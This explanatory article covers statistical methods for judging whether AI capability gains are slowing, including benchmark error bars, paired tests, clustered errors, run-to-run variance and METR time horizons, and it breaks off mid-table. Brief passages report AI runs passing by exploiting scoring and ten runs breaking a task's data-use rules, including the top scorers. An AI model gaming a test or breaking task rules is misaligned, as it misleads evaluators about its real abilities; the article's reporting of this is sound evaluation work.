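# Statistical detection of slowdowns in AI capability data

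## What a claim of slowing progress says, and the data behind it

Statistical detection of slowdowns in AI capability data means using statistical tests to judge whether AI systems are improving more slowly than before. The evidence is usually a capability series, which is a list of released AI models, such as GPT-5, each with a test score and a release date. These series are short, and many include only one or two dozen frontier models (the most capable available at a given date). Every score also contains some chance error, so a few disappointing releases in a row may reflect either a slowdown or chance. Much of the published evidence concerns speed-ups, which the same tests can detect.

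The research non-profit METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found acceleration on three of four measures (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026).

### From test scores to a series

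An evaluator builds a series by giving the same test to each AI model, scoring the answers and plotting each score against the model's release date. The slope of a line through the points is the rate of progress. The slope's meaning depends on the measure, and three measures are common.

The simplest measure is benchmark accuracy. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking rule, and accuracy is the share that an AI model gets right. For example, 150 correct answers out of 200 is 75%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is already close to that has little room to gain. On the same 200-question test, cutting errors from ten to two raises accuracy only from 95% to 99%. Epoch AI explains in its documentation that models of widely different capability get similar scores near 0% and 100%. A plot of accuracy against date therefore flattens as it nears 100%, even if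 the models keep improving at the same pace.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure in human units, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt each task against the clock and averages their successful times (using the geometric mean, which a single very slow attempt distorts less). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's value instead. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve of this form:

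log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, α reflects the AI model's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. On this curve, an AI model with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 has a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a four-hour task. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

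Analysts usually plot time horizons on a base-2 logarithmic scale, where one unit is one doubling. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per year.

The third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one scale because single benchmarks do not stay informative for long. Epoch AI introduced it in October 2025, using over three dozen benchmarks. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and fits them all jointly to the recorded results. An AI model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. At launch, a difference of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of time horizon. Each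 new batch of results changes the fit, so an old AI model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

Five entries from Epoch AI's list of scores for AI models released up to December 2025 show what such a series looks like:

| AI model | Release | ECI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
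| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"AI progress is slowing" can stand for at least three different claims, and each needs its own data.

One claim is that progress has reached a plateau, meaning the slope is now near zero. To support this, a series has to continue long enough after the supposed stop that growth at the old rate would have produced gains well above the noise. For example, the best ECI score rose by less than a point in the almost one year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. An observer could have reported a plateau from those scores in February 2024, but within ten months o1 scored nearly 16 points higher. No AI model since GPT-4 has led the index for as long; the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months,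 according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

A weaker claim is that progress is slower than before. If a time horizon doubled three times last year and once this year, its growth has slowed a great deal but has not stopped. Testing this claim means comparing two slopes, which requires enough AI models before and after the break (the date at which the trend changes), all scored on the same measure. A short period before the break is as much of a problem as a short period after it, though people tend to worry about the latter. Nobody can show that the rate has fallen without a good measurement of the earlier rate.

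The claim that progress will level off is a prediction, and it usually comes with an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. The early part looks so much like exponential growth that, as METR points out, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Supporting the claim therefore requires data that already show the bend, or evidence from outside the series, such as a known limit on computing power. The claim is also independent of the claim about slower progress, because a trend can continue at a lower slope with no sign of a ceiling, and a trend that will eventually level off may not have slowed yet.

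Progress that falls short of a forecast has not necessarily slowed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's measure. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those numbers are right, the extrapolations badly overstate what AI models can do in real work. Showing a slowdown would require comparing the companies' recent pace with their own earlier pace. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied, but this is still a comparison with forecasts.

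### Where the noise comes from

Chance enters a capability series at several stages, beginning with the choice of tasks. Another equally reasonable set would have given a different score. METR (2026), in a March research note on its modelling assumptions, considers this the most important source of uncertainty in time horizons, often shifting them by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the 34 tasks METR has made public, about 15% of the total, cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks at which it did very well. For most other AI models, the same change moved the result by only 5 to 10%.

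Scores also depend on which run the evaluator happened to record. AI models produce their answers partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators call this run-to-run variance and reduce it by repeating the test; METR launches six runs per task. Repetition helps less than one might expect, because runs of the same task usually have the same result. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If runs were independent given a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeat runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeating runs also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

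Scores also depend on how the test is set up. An AI model attempts METR's tasks inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and under a limit on how much text it may process. A poor scaffold or a tight limit lowers the score. Reviewers also have to catch runs in which the AI model passed by exploiting the scoring. The analysis can contain errors too. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%.

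The set-up also includes the human times, and errors in these matter most to a claim about slowing when they grow or change along the series. An error that affects all AI models alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an error that could change along the series and that the available data could not test. A change of scaffold halfway through a series could also produce a false bend.

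Finally, chance affects which AI models exist to be measured. Developers choose when to release models, and one may be unusually strong for its date while the next is a cheap variant. Evaluators also choose which models to include. METR describes its list as incomplete. After its May 2026 update, the list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and three missing points can affect the trend in a series of 15.

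Together these layers produce the scatter, which is the standard deviation of the points around the trend line. Independent errors add as squares, so the largest one has a disproportionate effect. If measurement error contributes 0.3 doublings and real differences between AI models contribute 0.4, the scatter is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 doublings, and perfect measurement would reduce it only to 0.4.

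### The statistical terms, on a commute

Suppose a commuter knows from years of records that the drive to work takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Roadworks begin, and the commuter wants to know whether the drive now takes longer.

The commuter times 25 mornings and gets an average of 31.5 minutes. That average is uncertain because another 25 mornings would have given a slightly different one. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For an average, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, here 5/√25 = 1 minute. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 29.5 to 33.5 minutes. Over many repeated studies, 95% of such intervals contain the true value. This one includes 30 minutes, so the data are compatible with no delay, and equally compatible with a delay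 of three minutes.

The commuter could declare a change whenever the average of 25 mornings falls outside 28 to 32 minutes. If the roadworks have no effect, chance alone will still push the average outside that band about 5% of the time, giving a false positive. If the roadworks add two minutes, the true average is 32, at the edge of the band, so the rule detects the delay only half the time. The probability of detecting a real change of a given size is the power of the test. With 100 mornings, the standard error falls to half a minute, the band narrows to 29 to 31, and the power rises to about 98%.

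Tests on short data series have little power, so a finding of "no significant slowdown" is weak evidence that progress has not slowed. The same problem affects tests for speed-ups. On the one measure where Epoch AI found no acceleration, it had only about a year of data from before the suspected break, and it noted that the test had limited power.

### An imagined series for the calculations

Real series differ in length, scale and quality, so the calculations from here on use an imagined one with known properties. Its time horizon doubles every four months, which makes three doublings a year, and its scatter is 0.5 doublings. With t in years and H for the time horizon:

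log₂ H = a + 3t + e

The constant a sets the starting level, and e is each AI model's random deviation from the trend, drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the trend line starts at one hour, it reaches 8 hours after a year and 64 hours after two. This growth rate is close to a measured one. When METR (2026) released its current task suite in January, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days, or 4.3 months.

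A scatter of 0.5 doublings, or two months of progress, is a factor of about 1.4, so roughly two-thirds of AI models land between 0.7 and 1.4 times the value on the line. Measurement error can be much larger at the top of the range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of growth in the imagined series.

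Even the milder scatter can cause false alarms. The difference between two AI models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 doublings. If the models are released two months apart, the expected gain is half a doubling, and the newer one will score below the older one about 24% of the time even though the trend has not changed. The chance falls to 8% for models released four months apart and about 2% for six months.

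## Deciding whether two benchmark scores really differ

Any claim about a trend depends on claims that one AI model scored higher than another. Simple formulas estimate the chance error in such a comparison, but measuring the effect of the test set-up requires experiments.

### The error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the formulas that later work has used or argued with. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that could have been in it. The quantity of interest is p, the accuracy an AI model would have on the whole pool, and the measured accuracy is an estimate of p. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides that variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

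SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. In practice the measured accuracy stands in for p.

AIME, a school mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 questions. A score of 80% on it has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points, and a margin of about 14 points either way. The margin is 5 points for a score of 85% on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, and about 4 points for 75% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real software faults. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions.

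### Small tests and scores near 100%

The margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many current benchmarks are too small for this approximation. The problem is easiest to see when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a 30-question benchmark, an AI model that answers every question correctly gets a standard error of zero, which implies that its accuracy on the whole pool is certain to be 100%. A model that misses one question gets an interval that extends to 103%.

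The formula also does badly when accuracy isn't near 0 or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each at several test sizes, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed results with replacement, were also too narrow.

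One replacement is the Wilson interval. The usual formula calculates the standard error at the measured score. The Wilson interval instead takes each possible true accuracy in turn, calculates the standard error there, and keeps the accuracy if the measured score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. A perfect score on 30 questions then rules out true accuracies below 88.6% and nothing else. The two methods compare as follows:

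| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 375 of 500 | 71.2% to 78.8% | 71.0% to 78.6% |

The other replacement is a Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the results. After S correct answers out of n, the plausible accuracies follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 88.8% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's. The main simulations somewhat favored this method because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution it starts from. When Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, the method still generally did no worse than the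 usual formula.

For a score of 75% on 500 questions, the choice of method for calculating the margin of error makes little difference. It matters much more for claims that scores are levelling off, because these tend to concern scores near 100%, where the usual formula gives its narrowest margins. On a small test, those margins are far too narrow.

### The error of a difference

Independent errors add as squares, so the standard error of the gap between AI models A and B is

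SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

If two AI models each score about 85% on separate sets of 198 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 3.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 7 points. A gap larger than that margin is statistically significant, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

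Two AI models' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, is no substitute for this calculation. If both scores have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9s, but the gap is already significant at 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.8s. For example, the data company Snorkel AI published a copy of the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, which tests AI models on command-line tasks. One entry scored 84.5% with a margin of 2.6 points and another scored 80.2% with a margin of 2.1, so their intervals overlap slightly, at around 82%. The gap is 4.3 points, which is larger than the margin of the difference, √(2.6² + 2.1²) = 3.3 points.

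Even this calculation wastes information when both AI models answered the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, and that shared bad luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Statisticians call the comparison paired, and its standard error is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the question-by-question correlation between the two sets of results. With r = 0.5, the standard error in the GPQA Diamond example falls from 3.6 points to 2.5 and the margin from 7 points to 5. An evaluator who kept the results for each question can calculate this without rerunning the benchmark.

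A correlation near 0.5 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of AI models across many benchmarks and found that the paired error of a difference is usually about as large as the error of one score, which matches the formula at r = 0.5. A reader who has only the published totals can therefore use the error of a single score as a rough error for the gap. This does not hold on multiple-choice tests where the models are close to guessing, because guesses are not correlated.

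When results are scored right or wrong, the gap in a paired comparison depends only on the questions that one AI model passes and the other fails. If A alone passes a share a of the n questions and B alone passes a share b, the gap is a − b and its standard error is √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n). Suppose two AI models disagree on 60 of 500 tasks, where A alone passes 35 and B alone passes 25. The gap is two percentage points, the standard error is 1.5 and the margin is 3, so the result is compatible with no difference.

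Small tests need an exact version of this count, called the sign test. If the AI models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Suppose they disagree on six of 30 questions and model A is right on all six. The bell-curve formula gives a 0.6% probability of a gap this large by chance. The exact probability is the chance that six coin tosses all land the same way, which is 3%, or five times as high.

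A claim that progress is slowing usually compares two gains, and that comparison is noisier than either gain alone. Suppose three successive AI models score 78%, 84% and 86% on GPQA Diamond, so the gain appears to fall from six points to two. The change in the gain is the third score, minus twice the second, plus the first, so the error in the middle score counts double. Even when the scores are paired by question with a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin on the change is about 9 points, well above the four-point drop.

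### How many questions a small gain requires

An evaluator can turn the formula round and ask how many questions a test needs. For 80% power with a 5% false-positive rate, the true gain has to equal 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 reach the threshold for significance, and another 0.84 put 80% of the possible results beyond it. If v is the variance of the difference on one question and δ is the gain, this gives

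n = 2.8² × v / δ²

When answers are scored right or wrong and the gain is small, v is almost exactly the share of questions on which the two AI models disagree. A benchmark needs 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.02², or about 2,400 questions, to detect a two-point gain between models that disagree on 12% of questions. Without pairing, it would need about 5,000 if both models scored near 85%. Miller's example, with a three-point gain and a variance of 1/9, requires 969 questions, and Miller suggests a minimum of 1,000 for new benchmarks.

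Many benchmarks for frontier AI models are smaller than that. At the same 12% disagreement, a 500-question test can detect a gain of 4.3 points with 80% power, and a 198-question test can detect a gain of 6.9 points. On a 198-question test, an AI model that really is two points better than its predecessor will produce a significant result only about one time in eight. If AI models improve steadily by two points per release, such a test will normally show several releases in a row with "no significant improvement". A trend line pools many AI models, so its power to detect a change of slope needs a separate calculation.

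### Questions that come in groups

All of these figures are for independent questions, but many benchmarks include several questions about one text, or many tasks from one software project. An AI model that misreads the text may fail all the questions about it, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the AI model did better than its average on both questions or worse on both. With Anthropic's models, the correction increased the standard error by a factor of 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage; 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages; and 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number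 of independent questions, so DROP is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. A comparison of two AI models needs the same correction, applied to the differences between their scores on each question.

When each group has m questions and the correlation between questions in the same group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on real results from benchmarks including GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, one small AI model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. Part of that difference arises because drawing 100 templates uses up much of the available pool, which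 makes the sets resemble one another. Still, the ordinary formula gave nearly the same margin of error in both cases, and with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Grouping matters much less in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. The project accounts for only about 3.4% of the variation in results. Scores on 40 tasks from two projects had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, against 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random, so the 40 gave about as much information as 26 random ones. But even a small correlation can increase the variance substantially when groups are large. If the 12 projects were of equal size, with about 42 tasks each, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 41 × 0.034 = 2.4. Error bars for generalising from these 12 projects to others would then need to be about one and a half times as wide.

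The clustered correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups, because it has to estimate the differences between groups from only those few. In Qiu's tests, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. When all 40 tasks came from a single software project, the intervals never contained the true score. Qiu proposes taking ρ from earlier results instead. On SWE-bench Verified, the published results of ten other systems were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

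### Question choice and run-to-run variance

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) covers both the choice of questions and run-to-run variance. To separate them, let pᵢ be the AI model's chance of passing question i, and suppose it attempts every question K times. The variance of its average score is then

(variance of the pᵢ) / n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (nK)

Only the second part shrinks when the evaluator runs the test again.

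For example, suppose an AI model takes a 30-question test, always solving 20 of the questions (pᵢ = 1) and solving each of the other ten 40% of the time (pᵢ = 0.4). Its expected score is (20 + 4)/30 = 80%. The variance of the pᵢ around 0.8 is (20 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.16)/30 = 0.08. The run-to-run variance comes only from the ten uncertain questions and is (10 × 0.4 × 0.6)/30, which is also 0.08. Each part contributes a standard error of √(0.08/30), or 5.2 points. Combined in quadrature, they give 7.3 points, the same as the single-score formula for 80% on 30 questions.

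| Runs averaged | Run-to-run part | Question part | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Sixteen runs cut the total standard error from 7.3 points to 5.3, and most of that improvement comes from the first four. Treating the 16 × 30 results as 480 independent answers would wrongly give a standard error of 1.8 points, about a third of the correct figure.

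Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They tested three openly available AI models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. Across runs of the same combination, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. One combination averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The single-score formula gives a total error of 2.1 points for that score, which leaves √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points, for the choice of questions. The two sources of error are about equal, as in the imagined test.

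The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into each word an AI model produces. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove run-to-run variance. Suppose a model's chances of passing a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 100%. The variance from question choice triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, but averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. In one of the scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues used, a model called DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. Runs at temperature zero still varied, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points, because rounding and the way servers group requests introduced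 small differences.

### When the choice of questions matters

Whether the error should include the question part depends on the claim. "This AI model is better at fixing software" is a claim about a pool of possible tasks, so the error has to include the luck of which tasks ended up in the benchmark. "This AI model does better on these 500 tasks" needs only the run-to-run part. Wang's example of the second case is a driving theory test with public questions, where the goal is to know exactly those questions. The same holds for a list of important unsolved problems. Most claims about AI progress are about the wider pool of tasks.

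The distinction explains two figures that seem to conflict. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs of each AI model are enough to detect a gain of two points, while the calculation for a new benchmark gave a requirement of about 2,400 questions. Nine runs amount to 4,500 attempts per AI model, and the conclusion holds only for the benchmark's 500 tasks. The distinction also matters for the Terminal-Bench leaderboard because, according to Wang, the benchmark's confidence intervals include only run-to-run variance. The significant gap of 4.3 points is therefore a finding about the fewer than 100 tasks in Terminal-Bench, and it may not extend to command-line work in general.

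In a paired comparison, most of the error from the choice of questions cancels, even when the claim extends beyond the questions on the test. Suppose a second AI model also always solves the 20 easy questions in the imagined test, and solves each of the other ten 60% of the time. The true gap is 6.7 points. With one run of each model, the standard error of the gap is 7.5 points, whereas question choice alone would give a standard error of only 1.7 points. Averaging 16 runs of each model cuts the standard error of the gap to 2.5 points. For a single score, averaging 16 runs cut the standard error only from 7.3 to 5.3 points.

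Wang found this pattern in most of the benchmarks studied. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical AI models must be 11 points apart for a significant result if the analyst uses neither pairing nor repeated runs. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Exceptions include tests at a low temperature, where the question part can be larger, and possibly METR's tasks, on which repeat runs usually agree.

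This helps trend estimates when every AI model answers the same questions, because a benchmark that happens to be easy raises all the scores and largely preserves the differences between them. The remaining luck is in how well particular questions happen to suit a particular AI model, as with Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's machine-learning tasks.

### Measured effects of the set-up

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested small AI models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics. Many of these models were built from a version of DeepSeek-R1 that averaged 28.7% on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Its scores over ten runs with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices, had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation over three runs of the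 same model was only 0.3 points. The paper also mentions standard deviations of up to 15 points, but that cannot be right for a 30-question test, because even if every question were a coin toss, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or about 9 points.

Several published improvements on that starting point disappeared in the re-test. Open-RS1, for instance, averaged 28.9%. DeepScaleR, however, averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. With ten runs of each model, the run-to-run error of the difference is √((4.8² + 6.6²)/10) = 2.6 points, so DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is more than three standard errors. With a single run of each, the error would have been 8.2 points, too large to distinguish DeepScaleR's result from Open-RS1's.

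Repetition matters even more when the test is a single task, since there are no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI models improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of three scaffolds and two AI models 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Comparisons based on three runs each put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44% of the time. A larger AI model from the same family scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference of about seven standard errors, but it scored lower in 28% of comparisons based on one run each.

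Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. Such runs can especially distort a record series, because records depend on the highest scores.

Random seeds cause chance variation that averages out over repeated runs, but a different prompt, scaffold or computer can shift every run in the same direction. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Those differences were not significant with 198 questions, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing anything. Hochlehnert and colleagues found larger effects on the small mathematics tests, where changing only the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points.

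Their results for hardware and software are harder to interpret. The same model's average on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. If each average came from the study's standard ten seeds, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of the five by about 4 points, so the hardware probably had some effect. Switching evaluation programs left one model at 26.6% and moved another from 22.2% to 17.7%, but each of those averages came from only three seeds, and that drop could easily be chance.

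The evidence on scaffolds is much stronger. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.5 points in each, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The gap is also larger than many differences between model generations, so a chart that mixes scaffolds may mostly reflect which scaffold each evaluator chose.

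An AI model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosts and found that scores differed for all of them. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures. Among the models it compared, the newer ones were affected more than the established ones. The latest point in a trend is therefore the most likely to be too low, which can look like a slowdown.

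The computing resources available to an AI model during a benchmark also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's processor and memory limits to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher without limits than under strict enforcement, a significant difference. Raising the limits to as much as three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes and did not change the score significantly. Above that level, the model could use approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory, such as installing large software packages. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless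 the set-ups are known to match.

When scores come from different evaluators, the error bars should include set-up effects. If each evaluator's set-up typically shifts a score by 2 points, and the paired chance error on 500 tasks is 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 2² + 2²) = 3.2 points. The margin of error then grows from 3 points to more than 6. Adding tasks or runs reduces only the chance error.

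A benchmark can also change under the same name. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 tasks for version 2.1, and AI models then solved several tasks that none had solved before. For version 4.0, it reset the time and computing limits, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two because all the latest AI models always solved them. Its maintainers require new runs for the new version. A chart that combined scores from the old and new versions could show a false stall, since removing tasks that every model solves lowers the average.

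Confidence intervals don't account for errors in the tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Even a perfect AI model fails a task that rejects correct solutions. If all the broken tasks did this, scores would level off near 70% however fast AI models were improving, and repeated runs would only make the false plateau look more certain.

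## Error bars on time horizons and composite indices

The error bar on a benchmark score depends mostly on the number of questions. A time horizon is the point where a fitted curve crosses 50%, so its error depends on the curve as well as the tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a further source of error because Epoch AI has to estimate the scale from the same results it uses to place AI models on it.

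### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. An AI model attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt is a pass or a fail. For each AI model, METR finds the values of α and β in the curve log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t that make the observed results most probable. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

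The fitted curve gives a time horizon for any success rate q:

log₂ t = (α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β

At q = 80% the logarithm on the right is 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% one. With a β of 0.6 that is 2.3 doublings, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an 80% time horizon of 24 minutes. METR (2026) explains in a January note on the limitations of time horizons that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. Two parameters determine the whole curve, so when an AI model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can become flatter and lower the 80% time horizon.

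METR computes the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. It then recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the time horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval. Drawing whole families serves the same purpose as Miller's clustered standard errors.

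A rough formula shows how wide the interval should be. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, with d independent tasks per doubling of length, and that many are shorter than the time horizon and many longer. Then

SE(log₂ H) ≈ 1 / √(βd)

Tasks in METR's suite range in length from one second to a little over 20 hours, or about 16 doublings, so 80 task families average five per doubling. If each family counts as one independent task and β is 0.6, the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58 doublings. The 95% margin is then a factor of 2.2 either way, close to the factor of two that METR describes as common.

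### Intervals in calendar time

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The upper end is 11.2 times the lower end, or 3.5 doublings. At four months per doubling, the interval covers 14 months of progress.

The interval is also lopsided, extending 1.4 doublings below the estimate and 2.1 above it. The AI model could therefore have been almost six months behind its measured level or more than eight months ahead. The upper side is longer because few tasks in the suite were long enough to rule out a high value.

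A six-month pause would leave time horizons 1.5 doublings below this trend, which is less than half the width of the interval. A measurement this imprecise of one AI model isn't enough to establish whether progress has paused.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

To locate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. The rough formula assumed plenty of both. If the suite stops near the time horizon, the data on one side are missing, and the curve's slope and its crossing point become hard to separate. Repeating the calculation with the same five families per doubling gives these results:

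| Longest tasks in the suite | Standard error, in doublings | Width of 95% interval, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Far longer than the time horizon | 0.6 | 2.3 |
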